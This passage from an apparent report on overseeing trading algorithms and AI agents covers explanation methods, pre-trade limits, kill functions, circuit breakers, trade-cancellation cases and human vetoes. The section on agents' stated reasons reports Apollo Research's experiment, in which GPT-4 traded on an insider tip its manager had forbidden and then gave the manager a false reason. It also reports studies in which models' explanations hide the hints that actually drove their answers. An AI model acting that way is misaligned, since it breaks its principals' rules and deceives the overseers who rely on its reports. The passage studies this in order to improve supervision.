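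4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's numbers for AlphaZero's games than from its numbers for human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

In the second stage, **v** has to satisfy

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where **z**⁺ₜ stands for the network's numbers in the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ for those in the inferior line. The concept is then at least as strong in the preferred line all the way along. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

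Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained, and four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The player then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

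Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved. The biggest gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The researchers explain that the advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the move "clever" for partly different reasons, including that the pawn on h6 gives White's pawns a target. Both justifications may be sound, but neither shows why AlphaZero preferred the move.

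In another puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on the first attempt but missed part of the plan behind it, and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the reason for a decision.

Luck or differences in puzzle difficulty could explain part of the gains. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises among ten changes would happen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but they call the study a proof of concept because it had few participants. They add that the players may have learned to look for complicated, counter-intuitive moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles could have tested this.

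### What Go professionals learned from programs

Go professionals have had years to learn from programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's preferred move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player loses three points and scores 97 out of 100.

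The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. The researchers identified the first move in each game that made its sequence new. These moves scored about 0.61 points lower than comparable moves before the strong programs appeared, and about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

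The players had apparently learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had followed a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Shin and colleagues leave open whether playing novel moves caused the improvement. Because the study used KataGo to rate moves, players who adopt its style could also score well where KataGo is wrong, as it sometimes is about large rings of stones.

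The change may have started before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" began to rise after 2008, when earlier Go programs were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Random play produced even more tension, so high tension isn't in itself a sign of skill. The researchers also found that human errors increase as fights accumulate, which suggests that professionals have learned to enter complicated positions more readily than to handle them.

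*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, concludes that strong programs disrupted Go only modestly and briefly compared with four centuries of games. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because play can improve permanently even if the variety of openings soon returns to its earlier trend.

### Using slow understanding in fast markets

A supervisor who sees an odd order may have only seconds to respond. Even after studying AlphaZero's lines, some of the world's best chess players chose its move in fewer than half of the new puzzles, with plenty of time for each one. A supervisor who has studied a trading program for months therefore shouldn't expect to recognise the reason for a new trade within seconds. Supervisors may also think of the right action without taking it. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another,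 perhaps because they were more used to existing strategies.

Understanding that takes a long time to reach is more useful before trading starts. Suppose a fund studies its model for three months and finds that its forecasts are useless when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is more than 5 cents. Engineers can redesign the model to use better data, and testers can run it on past days with wide gaps, just as someone who knew that Leela tends to choose safe moves would test it on sacrifices. The fund can also program a control that stops new orders when the gap exceeds 5 cents, so the supervisor doesn't need to understand the model when the control stops it.

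Understanding why the system acted is useful again after an incident, when reviewers have days rather than seconds to investigate. If they find that the gap was 2 cents during the bad trades, they know the familiar weakness was not the cause and restarting the program could repeat the losses.

### Explaining a trading model's forecast

Trading models are easiest to explain when people can read them, as with a formula with five inputs or a short list of rules. But McGrath and colleagues point out that the best-performing models are often not the easiest to interpret. A firm that already uses a complicated model can apply an explanation method to the finished model.

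One common kind of method gives each input a share of the credit for a forecast. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be added. Take a model that forecasts a share's return from its recent price trend and a score for the day's news. The forecast is 0% when both inputs have their average values. Today's trend alone would raise it to 0.2%, today's news alone would leave it at 0%, and the two together raise it to 1.0%. The Shapley values, in percentage points, are

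trend = ½ [(0.2 − 0) + (1.0 − 0)] = 0.6

news = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1.0 − 0.2)] = 0.4

The values add up to the whole forecast, which is convenient for a report, but they don't show that the model responds mainly to the combination of inputs. Without the news, the forecast would fall by 0.8 points, not 0.4. The values also don't show whether the link between these inputs and later returns is real or a coincidence in the past data.

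An explanation of the forecast leaves out everything that happens between the forecast and the order. If a typing error in the sizing rule made the fund buy ten times too many shares, the Shapley values would still look normal.

Analysts can also fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the complicated model's decisions. A tree that matches those decisions on 95% of days will differ on 12 or 13 days in a 250-day trading year, and these may well be the unusual days on which the supervisor most needs an explanation. Another option is to look for the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed a decision. This helps explain that decision, but the changed inputs may describe an impossible market, such as one in which a share's price rises on a day when nobody trades it.

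An explanation can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with what the model learned. McGrath and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a trained network and an untrained one looked the same. A firm can check for this by scrambling the weights in a copy of its model. If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't describe what the model learned.

### Agents that explain themselves in words

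An AI trading agent can give reasons in plain English, which most people find easier to follow than Shapley values. *LiveTradeBench* used another language model to record whether each agent's daily reasoning referred to its holdings, past prices or news. It also calculated that returns would have fallen if the agents had made their trades some days later, so the trades did depend on current market conditions. But neither result shows that an agent made a trade for the reason it gave.

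In 2023 the AI safety group Apollo Research showed that the reason a system gives for an action can differ from its actual reason. It had the language model GPT-4 act as a stock trader for an invented firm under pressure to make money, and gave it a tip about a coming merger. In many runs the model traded on the tip, although its manager had ruled out insider trading, and then gave the manager a different reason for the trade. The researchers could tell because they could also read the model's private notes, which referred to the tip. The scenario was artificial and the model is now old, but a supervisor who read only the report to the manager would have seen nothing wrong.

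Later experiments tested stated reasons more systematically. In a common design, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows it and whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises several such studies. Models, including advanced reasoning models, often followed the hint without mentioning it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions an added piece of information when, and only when, that information changed the decision. Over many cases, researchers can measure faithfulness as the correlation between influence and mention. For example, a firm adds a headline to the records of 100 trading decisions and runs its agent again. The headline changes the trade in 40 cases, and the agent mentions it in 30 of these. The agent also mentions it in 30 of the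 60 cases where the trade stays the same. The correlation is

φ = (30 × 30 − 10 × 30) / √(40 × 60 × 60 × 40) = 0.25

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agent named the true cause in three cases out of four, which sounds good. But when it mentions the headline, the chance that the headline mattered is 50%, not much higher than the 40% for all cases.

A firm has to run this test many times with and without the headline and compare how often the agent buys, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness have to account for this variation. Suppose an agent buys in 60% of runs without the headline and in 90% of runs with it. If the firm compares one run of each kind, the decisions will differ 42% of the time. If the headline had no effect and the agent bought in 60% of all runs, they would differ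 48% of the time. Single comparisons would make an influential headline look less important than an irrelevant one. Asking for explanations can make a model's decisions worse, so the firm should test the agent with the same instructions it uses in live trading.

Stated reasons still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do in related cases. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two small ones, misled every model that tried to use them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing the deaths of four women by acting. It chose to do nothing, and explained that it avoided acting when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to act.

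If the 7% rate applied to trading, a supervisor who read 200 explanations a day would see about 14 highly misleading ones. The real rate could be higher or lower, because these tests did not involve trading and the results varied a lot between sets of questions.

Explanations may be least reliable when decisions are complicated. *TriEx* (2026) had language models play a form of poker and explain their decisions, then checked the explanations against the odds and the action each model took. Contradictory, implausible or incomplete explanations became much more common once the players had shared cards and a longer betting history to consider. A trading agent's explanations could also get worse on a day with many news reports and large price moves.

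A firm should therefore record everything an agent received before each trade and the reason it gave for the trade. A reviewer can then remove one item at a time, such as a tip about a merger, and run the agent repeatedly to see which removal makes the trade less likely. This can reveal the cause even if the agent never mentioned it, but it may take hours, and by then the trade has gone through.

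## Stopping a system and reversing its trades

A supervisor can limit the damage from a trade even if it will take hours to learn why the system made it. The firm can check each order before it reaches the exchange, stop the system while it is trading, or try to have the trades cancelled afterwards. Acting early makes the firm less dependent on others, because it can reject its own order without asking anyone, but once a trade has gone through, the other party has a claim to it.

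### Limits that need no prediction

Suppose a fund limits its system's total exposure to €1 million, counting the shares it owns and its buy orders waiting on the exchange. It owns €700,000 of shares and has €200,000 of orders waiting when the system generates a new buy order for €150,000. That would bring the total to €1,050,000, so a pre-trade control rejects the order. The control only adds and compares numbers, so it works the same way whether the order comes from a clever strategy or a broken message link.

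The limit also caps the loss on what the fund owns at any moment. If prices fall by at most a fraction *m* before the fund can sell, then

loss ≤ exposure limit × *m*

With *m* = 20%, the fund can lose at most €200,000. It has to estimate how far prices might fall, but it doesn't have to predict any of the system's decisions. The waiting orders must count towards the total, because a control that counted only completed purchases would allow the new order, and the fund could end up owning €1,050,000 of shares.

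A faulty system can still lose much more than €200,000 without breaching the limit. Suppose it buys 10,000 shares at €50.02 and immediately sells them at €50.00, losing €200. If it does this once a second, it loses €12,000 a minute and passes €200,000 in 17 minutes, although it never owns much more than €500,000 of shares. The fund therefore also needs a limit on repeated trades or on the day's total loss.

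A size limit won't catch a system that buys shares in the wrong company if the order is the right size, or one that misleads other traders by placing small orders and then cancelling them. An order for €500,000 is routine in a large company's shares but might be half a day's trading in a small one's, so a single limit can't suit both. Limits at one firm also do little to prevent interaction effects. In the earlier example of selling rules that triggered one another, Programs A, B and C each sold only 10,000 shares, which a size limit would probably have allowed.

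The cap on losses holds only if the trader can't override the control. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block gives a warning that a person can override. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order into smaller ones. Hard blocks also reject unusual orders that the firm wants to send, so a firm may set their limits high and rely on soft blocks for orders below those limits.

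### Citigroup's error of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth \$58 million, but typed the value into the field for the number of units. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), by the regulator of conduct in UK markets, describes what happened next:

1. The error created a basket of 349 shares worth \$444 billion, over 7,000 times the intended amount.
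2. At 8:56 a.m. the order-entry system showed the trader 711 warnings in one pop-up window. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks.
3. Two kinds of hard block stopped \$248 billion of the basket. Another window then showed the value of the rest, about \$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
4. The execution system rejected seven more orders and passed the remaining \$189 billion to an algorithm that would spread the sale over the day.
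5. While the algorithm was selling, other controls suspended 242 orders worth \$163 billion.
6. The trader cancelled everything that remained at 9:10.

By then Citigroup had sold \$1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost \$48 million.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, states that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and none of them stopped the trader. Both regulators found that the long list of warnings was badly designed, but a shorter one might not have been enough, because the trader also accepted a window showing a single total that was more than 3,000 times too large.

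ESMA recommends making the trader do something more active than clicking, such as re-entering the order's details. If the trader had typed \$58 million at that point, the computer could have compared it with \$196 billion. The case doesn't show how often soft blocks work, because when a trader reads a warning and corrects the order, there is no loss for a regulator to investigate.

The hard blocks worked, but Citigroup had set the limit for a single share too high. It was \$2 billion, while the average order in the \$444 billion basket was about \$1.3 billion. Citigroup later reduced the limit to \$250 million. Even then, 349 orders just below the limit would add up to \$87 billion, so a basket also needs a limit on its total value. The London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London system also had no hard block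 that compared an order with the share's average daily trading volume.

The execution algorithm's slow schedule helped to contain the error. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the \$189 billion it had received, which gave the trader time to notice. Human monitoring did not help. The staff who normally monitored these trades were on leave, and the team covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team saw only eight of the alerts it should have seen because its software filtered out the rest. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

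The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

### Trading rules in the United States and the EU

The SEC, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), adopted what is now known as the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to:

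- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates;
- send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff responsible for surveillance.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer's trading program. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule doesn't mention a kill function and lets the broker set the size of each limit. It was already in force when Knight Capital's software malfunctioned in 2012, and the SEC's first case under it was against Knight.

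EU law is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must count each order toward these limits as soon as they send it. They must also count how often a strategy repeats an action, disable the system after a preset number of repetitions, and keep it off until a designated person switches it on again. The repetition limit addresses the repeated small losses that an exposure limit misses.

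RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function to monitor its trading in real time. The risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would cost \$850,000, so this deadline suits most faults, but the fastest ones still require automatic limits.

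The regulation also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. To use it selectively, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill function.

Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its procedures and its compliance with the law. The risk management function writes a report on the assessment, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies identified. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have shown that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind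 in heavy trading.

Both sets of rules let firms choose most of the numerical limits. This is sensible because a suitable limit for a large bank would be far too high for a small fund. But a firm can have every required type of control and still set limits as ineffective as Citigroup's \$2 billion limit.

### ESMA's 2026 briefing on systems that learn

RTS 6 does not mention AI. It requires firms to test an algorithm again only after a substantial update, which raises the question of what counts as an update when a model learns from new data every month. ESMA's briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. According to the briefing, it is good practice to consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. The briefing followed a review of pre-trade controls that regulators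 carried out in 2024 because of the Nordic flash crash of May 2022, which coincided with Citigroup's error.

ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. Suppose a fund retests its model only if retraining changes the average order size by more than 10%. If each monthly retraining increases the average by 3%, no single change triggers a test. But after four months, orders are 12.6% larger than in the last tested version, and after a year they are 43% larger. The fund can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last tested one rather than the previous month's.

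But retraining could leave the average order size unchanged and still make the model sell in situations where it used to buy. To detect this, the fund could run the old and new versions on the same past and invented market conditions and examine the cases where they disagree. Even a model that never retrains may need another test if the market changes, because its inputs will no longer resemble those in the original test.

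RTS 6 requires firms to ensure that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how their algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, advises firms to address their use of AI specifically in the yearly self-assessment. ESMA does not prescribe a method or say how accurate an explanation has to be. A firm could therefore give a fluent explanation of each trade that has little to do with the real cause, as language models sometimes do.

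A firm that buys its algorithm or model from another company remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or end algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent. It also expects limits to cover both a large order and the total of the smaller orders an execution algorithm splits it into. This keeps an algorithm stuck in a loop from trading more than the original amount, and would have stopped Knight's Power Peg.

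The briefing is not binding, but it interprets binding rules. It also explains how these rules relate to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act puts its strictest duties, including one on human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. Algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year. A trading system that deals directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements, such as telling them they are dealing with an AI. For now, the duty to supervise a trading algorithm in the EU therefore comes mainly from financial law.

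### What a kill function leaves behind

A kill function cancels a firm's open orders and stops it sending new ones, but the firm still owns whatever its system has already bought. Suppose a market maker buys €10 million of shares from a client, and its program starts selling index futures, such as the E-Mini, to protect the firm against a fall in the market. After the program has sold €2 million of futures, a supervisor stops it because of an unrelated alarm. The firm now has €8 million of unprotected, or unhedged, shares. If the market and the shares fall 3% before staff can act, the firm loses €240,000 on those unhedged shares, most of which the program would have avoided.

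Blocking a single order can also leave a firm unhedged. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup in May 2018. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it and bought 2 million shares, but they did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost \$2.7 million.

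A firm can reduce this danger by having options between carrying on and stopping everything. ESMA describes responses that affect only one order, or one algorithm in one share or market. A firm could also switch its system to a mode that allows only orders that reduce the firm's exposure, which works if the system has an accurate record of the firm's positions. The fund whose algorithm has stopped receiving confirmations has to find out its true position first, because an order that appears to reduce its exposure might increase it.

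Stopping a system can also harm other traders. Suppose four market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at every cent from €50.00 downwards. A sale of 8,000 shares uses up the offers at €50.00 and €49.99. If three of the market makers have switched off their programs, the same sale pushes the price down to €49.93. The seller gets less, as many sellers did when firms paused their programs during the flash crash of 2010.

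RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have another way to manage any remaining orders and positions. Firms must test these arrangements every year. But one firm's test can't show what would happen if its competitors shut down at the same time.

The firm's own kill function may fail along with the rest of its software. A companion regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member's access, and to cancel its unexecuted orders if it asks and is technically unable to do so itself. An exchange can therefore stop a runaway program from outside, but it doesn't know which of the firm's trades are hedges for positions elsewhere.

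### Circuit breakers in 2015 and 2016

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading after a large price move. The pause gives people time to check the news and place new orders. It also stops everyone's programs at once, so no firm has to choose between protecting itself and staying in the market. In the 2010 crash, the five-second pause in E-Mini trading came just before prices recovered. US exchanges later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far from their recent average.

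These pauses were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The worst problems were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Market makers normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket. If the ETF costs less than its basket, they buy the ETF and sell the shares in the basket, earning the difference. That morning many shares opened late or were paused, so market makers could neither value the baskets nor sell the shares to hedge. Many offered very low prices or withdrew.

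SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them in ETFs and similar products. The iShares Core S&P 500 ETF briefly fell by about a quarter, while the SPDR S&P 500 ETF, which tracks the same index, fell by less than 8%. Some pauses interrupted recoveries, because the low prices had become the reference point and a return to normal counted as an extreme rise.

Many investors' orders to sell at any price also contributed, as did late openings on the New York Stock Exchange, which would have made ETFs hard to value even without a circuit breaker. But pausing one security can make another less safe to trade, as it did that day. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause, relying more on an auction at the security's main exchange.

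From January 2016, China paused its whole stock market for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies rose or fell 5%, and closed it for the day if the index moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and about seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% in about 12 minutes, and the fall reached 7% only about two minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

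The likely explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the market closed, which economists call a magnet effect. Suppose selling at once costs an investor 0.5% of the value of her shares, and being unable to sell until the next day has an expected cost of 3%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a closure, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3%, so she waits. After a 5% fall and a pause, she may put the chance at 40%. Waiting now has an expected cost of 1.2%, so she sells, which pushes the price closer to the threshold for a closure. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) describes a similar effect in a theoretical model, where a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

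Investors also had other reasons to sell, including worries about the Chinese economy and currency. The index fell about 5% on 11 January without a circuit breaker. Two days of closures are therefore not enough to show how much of the selling the rule caused, although the speed of the final two-percentage-point drop on 7 January is hard to explain without it.

When the thresholds are far apart, investors returning from one pause probably have less reason to rush to trade before the next. The US market pauses for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses again at 13% and closes for the day at 20%. The index reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never the 13% one. EU exchanges must publish their policies on trading halts but may keep the exact thresholds secret, which makes it harder for traders to rush to trade before one is reached.

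### Cancelled trades after the flash crash of 2010

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price is too far from a reference price. After the crash of 6 May 2010, they used each share's last price at or before 2:40 p.m. as the reference and cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from it. If the reference price was \$50.00, an investor who had sold at \$20.00 got the shares back, but one who had sold at \$20.01 lost almost 60% of the shares' value.

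Cancellation can also hurt traders who helped steady the market. Suppose a market maker bought 1,000 of these shares at \$19 during the crash and sold them at \$45 a minute later, apparently earning \$26,000. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, because the sale price was only 10% below the reference price. The market maker now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at \$50, so it loses \$5,000.

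The exchanges chose the 60% figure only after the crash. Many trading firms told the CFTC and SEC that they disliked this and that uncertainty about which trades would stand affected their willingness to buy. A buyer who expects the exchange to cancel a cheap purchase has less reason to place an order when prices are collapsing and buyers are most needed. Letting every trade stand would have been worse for people whose automatic orders had sold good shares for a cent. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer rules that set the thresholds in advance, including 30% for events affecting more than 20 stocks.

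A firm whose program malfunctions can't rely on exchanges to cancel its trades. In Knight's case, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, and Knight bore the loss on the rest. The rule corrects only extreme prices. If a program buys a million unwanted shares at the normal price, the sellers have done nothing wrong and can keep the money.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered in 2020 whether an exchange could reverse trades between programs that no person had looked at. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with its own market-making program. B2C2, another market maker, traded there with a program written by one of its founders, Maxime Boonen. On 19 April 2017 the following happened:

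1. Quoine had changed passwords on its systems but overlooked its market-making program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders.
2. The order book became too thin for B2C2's program to calculate a price. It switched to a fallback that Boonen had set in advance, offering to sell the cryptocurrency ether for 10 bitcoin each. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.
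3. Quoine's software judged that two customers who had borrowed to trade were close to being unable to repay. It automatically bought ether to close their positions, and the best offers available were B2C2's.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had bought by mistake. Under the law of unilateral mistake, a contract can be void if one party is mistaken about an essential term and the other knows it. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, and its program could not know anything in the legal sense. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. The majority of the court therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the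 program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this.

The evidence did not show that he had. Boonen had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when the order book was too thin for normal pricing. The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not make the contracts void, because it was not about the terms of the trades. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would always work properly and let them trade close to the market price.

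One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. In his view, a human trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 shouldn't keep the gain just because it had left the decision to a program that couldn't detect the problem.

The majority's test makes completed trades more secure, since a court will not undo them merely because the price looks absurd later. But it depends on what a programmer foresaw, so it gives little protection against results that nobody foresaw. It is also hard to apply to a system that learns its own strategy, because the designer may never have thought about the type of trade in question. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat a system that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would work for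 such a system, but traders would be less sure which profits they could keep, because a price 30% away from the market rate is harder to judge than one 250 times the market rate.

Since the trades were valid, Quoine needed a right to cancel them, but its contract with customers stated that a completed order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at abnormal prices because of a system fault, but the court held that this warning had not become part of the contract with B2C2. The court also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel into the contract, so reversing the trades was a breach. EU rules require share exchanges to publish their policy on cancelling trades, including the procedures and how they settle disputes, which makes a disagreement like this one less likely.

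However, the judge refused to order Quoine to return B2C2's bitcoin because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial. The judge left the amount of compensation for a later hearing.

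## Human approval of decisions by AI trading agents

Quoine's staff noticed the trades a day late and had no right to reverse them. When a person must approve an agent's trades before they take effect, the firm has fewer bad trades to undo. But the person may also reject good trades, and the price can move while the agent waits for approval.

### When a veto pays

A veto improves results only if the losses it prevents exceed the gains it blocks plus the cost of delay. Let *G* be the total that an agent's winning trades would earn and *L* the total that its losing trades would lose. A reviewer judges each trade correctly with probability *r*. Reviewing all the trades costs *C*, which includes the reviewer's time and any price moves during the wait. The veto pays if

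*rL* > (1 − *r*)*G* + *C*

The table compares a reviewer who is right 60% of the time with one who is right 45% of the time. Each reviews 1,000 proposed trades at a cost of €2 per trade. Of these trades, 560 would gain €100 each and 440 would lose €100 each.

| | No review | Right 60% of the time | Right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the agent's proposals | €12,000 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
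| Losses prevented | – | €26,400 | €19,800 |
| Gains blocked | – | €22,400 | €30,800 |
| Cost of review and delay | – | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Final result | €12,000 | €14,000 | −€1,000 |

The break-even accuracy is (*G* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*), or 58% here, and it rises as the agent improves. If 700 of the 1,000 trades would win, the reviewer has to be right more than 72% of the time. A reviewer who is still right 60% of the time would then cut the profit from €40,000 to €28,000. A reviewer who is right less than half the time can help only if the agent loses money overall, and in that case switching the agent off would help more.

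These figures apply to a reviewer who judges every kind of trade equally well. In practice, a person who can't tell which shares will rise may still recognise an order for the wrong company. If the agent proposes ten such orders in addition to the 1,000 trades, and each would lose €2,000, a reviewer who catches only four of them and approves everything else prevents €8,000 of losses for a review cost of about €2,000. The review is therefore worth paying for, even though the reviewer almost never disagrees with the agent.

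### Human and engine teams in chess

Chess players have tried combining human and machine judgement since the 1990s. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had chess engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the computers' analysis. Engines at the time made enough mistakes, and suggested different moves often enough, that a person could get better results by choosing between them.

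Chess players now gain much less than they once did by overruling an engine. The best engines are rated hundreds of points above any human player, so a person who overrules one usually replaces a good move with a worse one. In correspondence chess, players may use engines and have days for each move. They can still reject an engine's move, but doing so seldom wins them a game, and most games between the leading players end in draws.

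People can usefully veto a far stronger program's moves if they can recognise its weakness. The Go program KataGo, for example, is weak in positions with rings of stones. An amateur's veto helps only in such positions, because vetoing KataGo's moves in general would lose games.

### Why reviewers misjudge algorithms

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people choose between a statistical model and human judgement. In some of their experiments, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do, then chose whether their own pay would depend on human forecasts or the model's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

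A trading reviewer often sees losing trades. If the agent in the example wins 56% of its trades and the results are independent, it will have about nine runs of five or more losses in 1,000 trades. A reviewer who starts vetoing after each bad run will block trades that are as likely to win as the earlier ones.

In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting a fund manager veto a few trades might therefore stop the manager from abandoning a good agent, even if the vetoes lose some money.

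Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This tendency can lead a reviewer to rely too much on automation and approve bad trades.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do worse in decision-making tasks than in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

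When people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. The veto condition predicts this pattern, because a weaker judge with a veto blocks more good decisions than bad ones. Results varied a lot around the average from task to task, and few of the experiments resembled trading.

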